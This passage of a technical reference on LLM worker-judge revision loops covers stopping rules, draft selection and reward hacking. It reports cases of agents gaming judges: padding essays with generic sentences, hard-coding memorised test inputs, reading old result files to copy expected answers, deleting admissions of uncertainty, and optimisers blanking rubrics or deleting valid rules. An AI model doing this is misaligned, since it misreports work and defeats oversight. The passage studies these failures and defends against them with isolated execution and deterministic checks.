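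On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, this rule stopped the loop in round 4 of 40 and used 91.6% fewer tokens than the full run. The version it returned scored 82.43% on unseen questions, against 82.00% for the full run. But that loop had 200 tasks to compare in each round, and the charging brief has only 12 criteria. With the paper's ε of 0.01 and the largest λ, the rule would stop only after 51 rounds without any change. Even if ε were one criterion per round, it would need seven such rounds. The method is better suited to improving an agent over many tasks than to finishing one document.

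**Drafts that stop changing in meaning.** A loop can compare successive drafts without a judge. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the loop calculates the distance between the two lists:

```
distance = 1 - cosine similarity
```

The rule in Shrivastava's *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* stops the loop when this distance has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. This check takes almost no compute, but a draft can be stable but wrong. If the worker in the charging example keeps citing accounts from the wrong year, the distance will be small. Correcting the year might also change the embedding very little, so the loop could stop just as the worker starts making small but important corrections.

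Shrivastava traces one run on the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", whose correct answer is no. The rule stopped the run in round four, when the distance had fallen from 0.144 to 0.007. Over those four rounds, the answer grew from 16 words to 162. Javaji and colleagues found a similar pattern in code, which tended to grow longer with little change in meaning.

**No tool use or no progress.** Claude Code and Codex can stop automatic continuation when the worker no longer uses tools. Inactivity is a useful warning, but a worker can keep using tools without making progress. In *Knowing When to Stop*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Li (2026) gave Claude Code's goal loop an unreachable target. The goal was a Lighthouse score of 100 for a web page, but an artificial delay of 2.2 seconds limited the score to about 89. The agent raised the score from 26 to 89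 for $1.40, then spent another $2.84, two thirds of the total, without improving it. It kept compressing the HTML and rerunning the test, so a rule based on tool use would not have stopped it. A patience rule based on the Lighthouse score probably would have.

In Li's test, the worker correctly identified the delay and declared the goal impossible at about the fifth try, but the judge sent it back 14 times. A single run doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that adding an "impossible" verdict is not enough to make a loop stop. A script that measured the server's delay could have settled whether the goal was reachable.

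A cap on rounds, time or money can interrupt a worker that is about to succeed. Each cap also limits only one of the three. A cap of five rounds does not prevent one very expensive round, and Li's rounds became more expensive as the transcript grew. If the program checks its budget only between rounds, it can overspend during a round, so it should reserve enough money for each round before starting it.

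### Why the loop needs an unconditional cap

Any rule that depends on the drafts or the verdicts can fail to stop the loop. The judge may reject every draft. The worker may alternate between two versions, so the meaning never settles. If the scores alternate between 6 and 7, a rule that waits for two consecutive rounds without a rise over the previous score never stops the loop, because the score rises every second round.

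Comparing each score with the best so far prevents that loop from running forever. The charging brief's score is a whole number from 0 to 12, so its best score can rise at most 12 times. With a patience of two rounds, the loop must end within 27 rounds. This limit is very loose, and it fails if the judge stops returning valid scores.

Shrivastava's termination proof relies on a simpler fail-safe clause, which ends the loop when a counter that rises by one every round reaches its maximum. No setting can disable the clause.

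The proof assumes that every round finishes. If a tool never responds, the counter stops rising and the loop hangs. A deployed loop therefore also needs a time limit, enforced by a separate program that can end a stalled call.

### The last draft or the best one

At the cap, the basic loop returns its latest revision, but a loop can instead save every draft and choose among them. Wu and colleagues compared several choices on 500 problems from their stress test, where the judge voted eight times on each draft:

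| Draft returned | Correct |
|---|---|
| The first draft, without revision | 70.0% |
| The first draft accepted by a majority | 69.0% |
| The draft with the most votes | 69.6% |
| The last draft accepted by a majority | 50.4% |
| The last of five revisions | 11.6% |

Returning the last draft is reasonable only if revision reliably improves the work. In one setting, the last accepted draft did much worse than the first, even though both had passed the same judge, because later drafts had been through more harmful revisions. In the ordinary setting, where revision rarely broke a correct answer, the last of five revisions was much better than the first draft. *MMG2Skill* (2026), which gave agents five attempts to improve skills taken from human guides, found that always using the latest attempt could make results stagnate or get worse, especially in strategy games.

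Keeping the best draft requires only a small addition to the loop:

```
if verdict.score >= best_score + margin:
    best, best_score = draft, verdict.score
```

With a margin of zero, a slightly lucky score is enough to replace a better draft. Wu and colleagues therefore tested a rule under which a new draft replaced the saved one only if it received at least five more votes out of eight. The margin mattered most with a Llama judge that accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. With that judge, the rule returned a correct answer 79.3% of the time, close to the 80.3% without revision. Choosing the draft with the most votes did 45 points worse.

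The cautious rule's margin lowers performance when revision works. In the ordinary setting, the rule reached 81%, compared with 87.5% for always revising five times. The rule is most useful when the developer has little evidence that the judge can tell good drafts from bad ones.

When a rubric has required criteria, the loop should return the draft that meets the most of them and use the total score only to break ties. If it ranked drafts by total score alone, a charging brief with 11 points and an invented quotation would beat one with 10 points and no invented quotations.

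Which draft to revise next is a separate choice. The systems that Yin and colleagues studied revise the best version found so far, so a harmful change does not carry over into the next round. Their stopping method then estimates when worthwhile improvement ended and returns the version from just before that point. On SearchQA, it stopped in round 4 and returned the version from round 1.

This differs from choosing the highest score. On a mathematics benchmark, a full run would have reached a version in round 16 that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning. That version scored well because "A" was often correct, so a rule that kept the best score would have selected it. Yin and colleagues' method stopped in round 8 and again returned the version from round 1.

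### When another round is worth its cost

In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman published a classic solution to the problem of when to stop searching. A person faces several closed boxes, knows what prizes each might hold and how likely they are, and pays to open each box. They can stop at any time and take the best prize found. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) applies Weitzman's solution to choosing among AI models, and *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each new answer from a language model as another box.

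If every try costs *c* and has a quality *X* drawn from the same distribution, the best policy is to stop once the best quality so far reaches *z*, where

```
E[max(X - z, 0)] = c
```

The left side is the average improvement from one more try when the current draft has quality *z*. This improvement equals the cost.

Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and each try costs 0.02. If a perfect brief is worth $50 and a useless one nothing, that is $1 per try. The equation becomes

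```
(1 - z)² / 2 = 0.02,   so   z = 0.8
```

A person with a draft of 0.8 has a 20% chance of beating it on the next try, by 0.1 on average, so the expected gain is 0.02. Someone who stops at the first draft of at least 0.8 needs five tries on average and ends with an average quality of 0.9. Subtracting 0.10 for the tries leaves a net value of 0.8, compared with 0.48 for taking the first draft.

When the boxes differ, each has its own *z*, and the person opens the box with the highest *z* first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives an example in which the better first choice has a lower average prize and a higher cost, but a better chance of a very large prize. A designer could use the same reasoning to choose between a cheap, predictable worker and an expensive one that occasionally produces an excellent draft.

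A revision loop breaks several assumptions of Weitzman's rule. Each draft depends on the previous one and on the judge's feedback, so the drafts are not independent draws from one distribution. If gains shrink, a *z* based on early rounds makes the loop continue too long. If gains come only at the end of a series of revisions, as in some of the mathematics runs, the loop may stop too soon. The designer also rarely knows the distribution for a new task, and the cost per round may rise. Most importantly, the rule assumes that opening a box reveals the prize exactly, but a judge gives only a noisy estimate of quality.

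Wu and colleagues derive a rule that fits revision more closely. Let *b* be the probability that the current draft is good. Another revision changes that probability by

```
(1 - b) × fix rate - b × break rate
```

If we ignore cost, the loop should stop once *b* reaches fix rate / (fix rate + break rate). If revision fixes 30% of bad drafts and breaks 10% of good ones, the threshold is 75%. In the earlier example with 30% good drafts, one acceptance raised the probability that a draft was good to only 66%. Another revision would raise it to about 70%, so it could be worthwhile even though the judge had accepted the draft. With the rates from the stress test, the threshold is only 29%, so the loop should often keep a draft that the judge has just rejected.

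If avoiding a round is worth two percentage points of success, the 75% threshold falls to 70%. The rule accounts for only the next round, and it needs labelled examples of drafts before and after revision. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 pairs.

In the stress test, the rule achieved 72.2% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for never revising, but the difference could be due to chance. In the ordinary setting, it achieved 84.5%, three points below always revising. With the weak Llama judge, the rule's estimates of the judge's errors were wrong, and accuracy fell to 22.3%. The rule is a good way to think about the decision, but a developer should compare its results with never revising before using it.

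*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of gathering more evidence before deciding whether to revise. Two drafts may have the same low probability of being correct but need different treatment, and a single threshold on that probability cannot distinguish between them. A quick test may be the best next step for a draft that no one has checked, while revision makes more sense for one that has already failed that test.

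Across six models and nine coding benchmarks, this approach helped most when the final test was resource-intensive and the lighter checks were informative but imperfect. When the final test needed few resources, running it every time worked better. For the charging brief, the final test might be an analyst's review, while opening a link takes almost no time, so the loop should check all the links before sending the brief to the analyst.

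### Sixty questions under seven rules

Shrivastava's June 2026 study compares several stopping rules on the same drafts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote, criticised and judged answers to 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The experiment generated six rounds once for each question and then calculated where each rule would have stopped, so no rule could look better just because it happened to get better drafts.

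The judge's score, from 0 to 1, combined four measures of the answer and its supporting passages. The token counts below include the judge's work only when a rule needed it to decide:

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
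| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.670 |
| Stop when the meaning settles, without a judge | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Combine the signals and judge every round | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
| Choose the best-scored round afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

The judge-free rule used 38% fewer tokens with almost no change in the average score, but the scores varied too much to rule out a loss of more than 0.02, the margin set for the comparison. A fixed limit of three rounds used even fewer tokens and scored about the same. The study shows that six rounds were too many for these questions, but not that comparing meanings is better than setting a lower fixed limit.

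Judging every round more than doubled the cost, even though the loop ended after 2.4 rounds on average, because the judge's calls used more tokens than the skipped revisions would have. The critic never approved an answer early, so its rule saved nothing. Returning the first draft scored highest among the practical rules, but its 0.030 advantage over running six rounds could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17). Revision might help more with a long brief, because HotpotQA answers are short and the model could often answer correctly in one draft.

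Choosing the best-scored round gives a gain of 0.115 over the sixth round. Shrivastava interprets this as evidence that a much better draft exists for each question, if a rule could find it. The gain is 0.085 over the first draft, which was better than the sixth and took fewer rounds to produce.

Noise alone could explain a gain of this size, because the same scores selected the best round and graded it. Suppose all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed. The highest of six such errors is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.09, the selected round would appear better by

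```
1.27 × 0.09 ≈ 0.114
```

Noise of 0.09 is plausible for a small judge. In Sunkavalli's essay study, random variation and errors specific to each essay together had a standard deviation of about 0.07 on the same scale. Successive drafts may share some of the judge's errors, which would reduce the effect. But two of Shrivastava's four measures, context precision and context recall, normally grade the retrieved passages, which stayed the same in every round, so differences in these measures would probably be noise.

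The gain's *p*-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ does not rule out this explanation. The highest score can never be lower than the sixth round's score, so even pure noise would produce a consistent advantage. The experiment also saved each draft's score and reused it, so the results do not show how much the judge's scores would vary if it scored the same draft again.

A fair test would use one set of scores to choose the best round and new scores, preferably from people or a different judge, to grade it. The gain of 0.115 would disappear if all six drafts were equally good, and about half of it would remain if the drafts' true quality varied as much as the judge's errors.

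## How revision can please the judge without doing the task

Revision can widen the gap between a draft's score and its quality, because the judge's comments steer each new draft towards whatever the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

### From feedback to a false accept

In the charging brief, the judge twice objected to the source for the operator's loss, first a news site and then a press release, and the worker replaced it each time. The judge never mentioned the year, so nothing prompted the worker to look for later accounts, and the loop stopped with that fault still in the brief.

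*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes how a loop removes the errors its checker can detect and keeps the rest, because it cannot distinguish an error the checker misses from a correct answer. The paper studies a system that also retrains the worker, but the argument applies equally to revising one draft.

The loop still helped somewhat in the charging example, since annual accounts are a better source than a news article. In reward hacking, the score rises without such an improvement, which can happen through selection or adaptation.

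The loop can select bad drafts that the judge wrongly passes, even if the worker learns nothing. The worker's drafts vary, and the judge sometimes makes mistakes. The loop sends each rejected draft back for revision and keeps the first one that passes, so it stops at any bad draft whose faults the judge misses.

In adaptation, the worker uses the judge's comments to produce drafts that the judge is more likely to pass. Suppose the worker admits in a draft of the brief that it could not confirm the break-even figure, and the judge fails the draft on one criterion because of the admission. The worker can look for better evidence, or it can delete the admission, which is easier and may be enough for the next draft to pass.

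Neither process requires an intention to deceive. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a system can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing it, because keeping high-scoring outputs is enough.

Selection gets worse with more tries, so a lower cap on tries limits it. Adaptation depends on what the worker can learn from the judge's comments, and it can succeed in a single revision. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a checker with a good record on single drafts can therefore accumulate false accepts when a loop keeps using it. It gives a statistical procedure that limits the probability that the first accepted draft is bad, even when the worker adapts to earlier rejections.

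### The first demonstrations

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a loop much like the one in this reference. One model revised 23 personal essays from college applications, and a second copy of the same model judged each version on grammar, depth, detail and style. The loop ran for five rounds. Three people then graded each version with the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

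When GPT-3.5 both revised the essays and judged them, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The same model scored each version outside the loop, without seeing the earlier rounds, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a model as the judge. Grammar was the only criterion on which the judge and the human raters agreed that the essays kept improving.

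In one published run, the judge suggested that a story explore how an experience had shaped a student's leadership style. The worker left the story almost unchanged and added two general sentences stating that the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their style. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9. When the worker returned the same text in the next round, the score fell to 8, so part of the increase may have been noise.

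When the worker and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays, a small gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way. The result still supports giving the judge a fresh context.

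A separate 2024 paper, by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and others, studied a loop that revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Jane Pan and colleagues note that this harmed a second objective, whereas the essays in their own study got worse by the standard the judge was supposed to apply. *LCO* (2026) repeated the tweet task with four model families or versions, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and toxicity grew in 50% to 80% of the runs that had no special protection. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that repeated in-context reflection could also lead GPT-4o and o1-preview to game a task's specification, even without training on such tasks.

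### What newer experiments change

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the essays. Its judge still gave inflated scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. More capable models might therefore avoid the problem, and *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found partial support for this. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, along with tests for each feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none did as well on them as on the visible ones.

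For Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under three ways of organising the search. More rounds did not reliably shrink it, and the most severe cases often got worse. In one run, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, although an honest program with ordinary bugs would fail the same hidden tests. The agents were also working against test suites, so the figures do not measure how often a current model would exploit an LLM judge.

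Kim shows that a loop can lower quality for a different reason. In the table-conversion loop, the worker revised each of its HTML versions of 476 financial tables seven times. Average similarity to the correct table, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.792 to 0.772. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% got better. In a control run, the worker saw its previous output and a general instruction to improve it, but none of the judge's comments. The average loss was the same on the 99 tables that both runs completed.

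So the comments did not cause the loss. Kim attributes it to the model damaging correct parts of the table while rewriting it. Telling the model to preserve the structure made severe losses rarer but did not improve the tables. Someone who saw only a steady score and falling quality might blame reward hacking and rewrite the judge's feedback, which would not have helped here.

False accepts can also preserve an error by removing any reason to change it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, its odds of accepting its own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times its odds of accepting other models' errors. When the verdicts were used as feedback in a five-turn loop,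 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted at the end. At most 5.9% were corrected. A fresh context helped in the essay experiment, but it was not enough here.

Some loops seem to produce real improvements. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI reviewer guided revisions of 30 scientific papers, and its average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, counting each paper's highest-scoring revision. Scores from a second AI reviewer, which had not guided the revisions, also rose. *AppliedScientist* concludes that the quality gains were real. The second reviewer's scores make it less likely that the revisions exploited one judge's peculiarities, but the two reviewers may have similar preferences, and counting only the highest-scoring revisions exaggerates the gain.

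The score gains in *HLER* (2026), which had agents write and revise economics papers, are easier to believe. Over 12 runs, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3, with clarity up 2.1 points and novelty up only 0.3. This is roughly what we would expect if the revisions really improved the papers, since rewriting can make an argument clearer but rarely makes it more original.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

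*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the gap between a judge's verdicts and the truth. Its main experiment trained a model on the judge's verdicts, so it shows what sustained optimisation against a judge can do, which is a much stronger pressure than a few rounds of revision. The small model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged them without seeing the dataset's solutions. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The whole process ran twice.

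A check hidden from both the worker and the judge compared the worker's answers to 1,319 new problems with the correct solutions. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused it to grow.

The gap follows from the judge's two kinds of error. The judge's pass rate combines correct answers that it accepts with wrong answers that it accepts, and subtracting accuracy gives an identity:

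```
pass rate - accuracy = (1 - accuracy) × false accept rate
                       - accuracy × false reject rate
```

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false accept rate 0.651 and the false reject rate about 0.036. The judge's pass rate therefore already exceeded accuracy by 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. Training raised this gap to 0.74, mostly by making wrong answers more likely to pass. In one of the three runs, the false accept rate reached 0.91. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before training and neatly structured, but contained arithmetic mistakes. LLM judges can also pass text because of superficial features unrelated to its correctness.

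The identity implies that the gap cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by making the worker answer without reasoning. When the worker could reason, its accuracy before training was 0.84, and the gap after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where the model started at 0.89, the judge's scores were not inflated. A capable worker on an easy task therefore gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. But the later rounds of a loop contain mostly harder tasks, on which even a capable worker may have low accuracy.

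The result also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both worker and judge, three of five training runs showed clear inflation and two showed none.

### The same effect without training

Zhou's experiment with best-of-N selection is closer to an agent loop, because the worker's weights never change. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, judged them itself, and returned one it had accepted, if any. Hidden unit tests measured whether the returned program worked.

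| | One program | Chosen from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts it | 47% | 88% |
| It passes the unit tests | 27% | 29% |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Sixteen tries almost doubled the pass rate and added two points of real success. Selection alone produced this effect, since the worker wrote the programs independently and received no comments. A loop of three to five rounds has fewer tries, but it also gives the worker feedback, which can make later drafts better or just more likely to pass the judge.

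A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap at 16 tries to 0.38 on the same programs. The judge's instructions mattered even more for Llama-3.1-8B. Under a strict prompt it rejected too much, giving a gap of −0.11, and under a lenient prompt the gap on the same programs was 0.72. In a smaller test on 30 competition mathematics problems, another model judging its own answers had a gap of 0.35 at 16 tries.

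These models have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger judge should do better on the same problems. But people also give stronger workers harder tasks, so the judge's ability to catch the worker's mistakes may improve less than either model does.

### Why panels share errors

A panel of judges from different companies, meant to catch mistakes that one model misses, can still accept many wrong answers. Zhou tested a panel of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. After the training described above, the panel still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average and 55% in the most favourable run.

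In that most favourable run, the three judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, about 47% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by all three. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from the judges' high individual acceptance rates, and their shared errors added another eight percentage points.

According to Zhou, this happens because a judge without the correct solution mainly assesses how plausible an answer looks. Different models rate plausibility similarly, so making a wrong answer more plausible makes all of them more likely to accept it. A majority vote cannot correct this, nor can any other rule in which an additional approval never counts against an answer. When Zhou used the panel as the training signal, the panel's false accept rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate also rose, from 56% to 85%, for a larger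 judge that had taken no part in the training.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found shared errors in ordinary text that no system had optimised against a judge. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors, *r*, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

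```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × r)
```

Because their errors were correlated, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

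Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, but people often disagree about these sentences. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings, and a rubric with specific criteria could produce fewer of them. Panels sometimes help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts checked product data. They were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a second family adds more than a second prompt for the same model, though much less than a second independent opinion would.

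### Making the judge answer first

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the worker's. When the judge was only told to solve the problem independently, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it first had to write a line beginning "My answer:", the rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the worker's answer throughout. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

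Completely hiding the worker's answer worked equally well. The judge then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. When this method was used as a training signal, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

The remedy works because two independent errors rarely coincide. A judge that really answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

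```
false accept rate ≤ 1 - judge's own accuracy
```

where accuracy refers to the problems that the worker got wrong. Zhou puts this limit at about 0.07. A rate of 0.719 is ten times higher, which shows that the judge was not solving the problem independently when it only had an instruction to do so.

The experiment was unusually favourable to this method. The worker had to answer without reasoning and was right about 20% of the time, while the same model was right about 93% of the time when it attempted the problems as a judge. In most loops the worker can reason, and the problems it gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too. On the programming problems, when the judge answered first, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for the 8B judge but grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7B judge, which usually could not solve the problems.

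Hiding the answer from the judge prevents it from copying a mistake, but it can still make the same mistake itself. When Jin and colleagues had their models solve a medical question again without seeing the wrong answer, the models repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases.

Their alternative is to give the answer a small test that it could fail. The model first produces a rival answer and identifies one visible feature that would distinguish the two. A fresh copy of the model then checks the image for that feature without seeing either answer, and its observation determines which answer is supported. In a preliminary test, this caught 23.9% of false accepts and wrongly withdrew 12.1% of correct accepts. The success was modest, but the judge needed no reference answer or stronger model.

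Parts of the charging brief suit both methods. Before opening the draft, the judge could search for the operator's latest annual or quarterly report and write down its date. It could also calculate a break-even utilisation from the cited costs and compare the result with the brief. But it cannot write down in advance a single correct sceptical source or market summary, because many would be acceptable. Zhou leaves such open-ended work to future research.

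### Tasks without a single answer

A rubric for open-ended work can favour the wrong qualities. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked a model to write rubrics for judging how a text continued, and used them to compare expert human writing with a model's version. The first rubrics gave the model's writing an average of 7.6 and the experts' 3.4. They penalised the experts' deliberate omissions and rewarded surface polish as if it were skill. A loop that used such a rubric would have made good prose worse while raising its score.

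After another model had revised the instructions for writing rubrics over several rounds, scores on separate validation examples averaged 5.0 for the experts and 2.7 for the model they were compared with. The revisions were made specifically to make the experts win, so the reversal does not show that the new rubrics are a good measure of writing quality in general. The method also required a collection of expert examples, which a company that wants one market brief is unlikely to have.

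This problem remains even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with rubrics and then had strong judges compare the results without a rubric. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with a weaker judge and by 0.95 points after training with a stronger one. The models had learned to meet the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric did not mention.

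*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a medical case in which about 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that required an answer to include something. Training made the answers more complete but much less concise and somewhat less accurate. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

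The charging brief has the same weakness. All seven content criteria require something to be present, and none of the 12 criteria limits the brief to the one page the company asked for, so a worker could meet them all with a three-page brief. Adding the length limit would fix this case, as would a criterion that fails a brief for including irrelevant material, but the developer has to notice each missing criterion.

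*Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step to make the rubric harder for the model to exploit with a fixed template. A loop could similarly leave some criteria out of the feedback. The drawback for a short brief is that the worker cannot deliberately correct a fault that nobody has described.

### Training, selection and prompts compared

Training can lead a model to exploit a judge's mistakes more than a few revisions can. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply late in training while the evaluator's reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop. But Wahi compares training, selection and automatic prompt revision, and finds that no ranking of their danger holds in every case. The outcome depends on which mistakes the judge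 makes and how easily each method produces outputs that trigger them.

Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs of known quality and two faulty judges. One judge overrates outputs that the worker rarely produces. The other gives its highest score to the worker's most common output, which is worthless. If a system always returns the highest-scored draft, the average true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 is:

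| Drafts to choose from | Judge overrates rare outputs | Judge overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

With the first judge, a cap of eight drafts gives the best result, and harm appears only after many more. With the second, a cap of three already gives a much worse result than a single draft. A low cap therefore protects against rare judging mistakes but not against common ones.

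*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, true quality in this kind of selection can change direction at most once as the number of drafts grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper compares the harmful cases to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A developer can look for the peak by measuring real quality at several caps on the number of drafts, but can't find it from the judge's scores alone, because they keep rising.

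The methods also differ in how long their effects last. A flaw that gets through one run of selection affects one brief, while training affects everything the model writes afterwards. Revised prompts fall in between. They affect every later task that uses them, but a person can read them and change them back. This persistence matters for agents that save lessons from one task in a memory or skill file for the next. In a production system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a prompt optimiser arrived at wording the judge favoured without any hint to look for it.

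Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested how readable such shortcuts are in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. In one task, a model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and list every reason its links might be invalid. A judge read the whole response, so admitting a weakness could lower the score. The optimised prompts led the model to stop criticising its own answers, much as the worker in the charging example might delete its admission about the break-even figure.

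Across three tasks, prompts that produced frequent reward hacking usually described the strategy openly. Models trained on the same tasks mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When another model deleted the instructions for reward hacking from the prompts, the judge's scores fell and real quality rose. The setup made these results easier to get, because most runs had explicitly asked the optimiser to look for such strategies, and the model that edited the prompts knew which one to remove. Wahi adds that being able to read a prompt does not make its effects predictable, because a short instruction can change a model's behaviour on many untested inputs.

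## Checks that the judge cannot override

If revision tends to produce drafts that the judge wrongly approves, a better judge reduces the problem without removing it. Another remedy is to stop the loop only when the judge approves a draft and the draft also passes deterministic checks. The judge can still reject a draft, but it cannot override a failed check.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 field report by the engineer Vansh Wahi, describes a production system built this way and the failures that led to that design.

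### Loops that rewrite prompts

Wahi's loops improve a prompt, the instructions that another model follows when it reviews a contract or rates code. In each round, the system runs the prompt on a suite of test cases with known answers, analyzes the failures, edits the prompt and runs the suite again. The loop stops when the pass rate has not improved for three rounds. Nine of the ten suites cover legal and commercial documents, with 9 to 100 cases each. The tenth covers code quality in 54 source code directories.

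A false accept does more damage when a loop edits a prompt than when it revises a market brief, because the accepted prompt stays in use. But a loop that edits a prompt can also measure whether an edit helped by testing it against a suite with reference answers. A new market brief has no reference answer, so this check does not carry over directly.

### How the score misled the loop

In early runs, the agents that reviewed contracts could open files, and their workspace still held results from previous tests. Some agents listed the folder, opened a result file and copied the expected answer to the current case. On a suite of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%. Without the old files and the tools to read them, the score was 68.1% (32 of 47). Six suites showed the same pattern, with perfect scores in the compromised runs and scores of 35.3% to 88.9% in the clean ones.

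A mistake in the suite exposed the copying. One case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. An honest review would not report that, so no honest run could score 100%.

In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no scores, and the program that read its replies silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder as its best candidate. A constant score can beat a real judge whenever the reference scores lie near the middle of the scale. If people give three programs 2, 3 and 4 and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.33. Answering 3 every time gives an error of 0.67.

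Another failure came from incorrect reference answers. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause was not compliant. One agreement was labelled "compliant" although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked the report as a false alarm, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt to make the agent's output match the label.

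Wahi also tuned the prompt of a code-quality judge until its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 12 of 15 directories (80%). With the same prompt, the judge matched 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If the 15 are among the 54 and the judge still matched 12 of them, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The drop suggests overfitting, though part of it may come from the change of grader, because a model produced the reference scores for those 39.

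### Separate powers to propose, judge and apply

Several of these failures were possible only because one component had permissions it did not need. An agent that can read the answer file will sooner or later read it. The first safeguard is therefore isolated execution, which means running the agent under test without file tools, in a workspace that contains no old results. This prevents the agent from reading the answers, whereas an instruction not to look would only discourage it.

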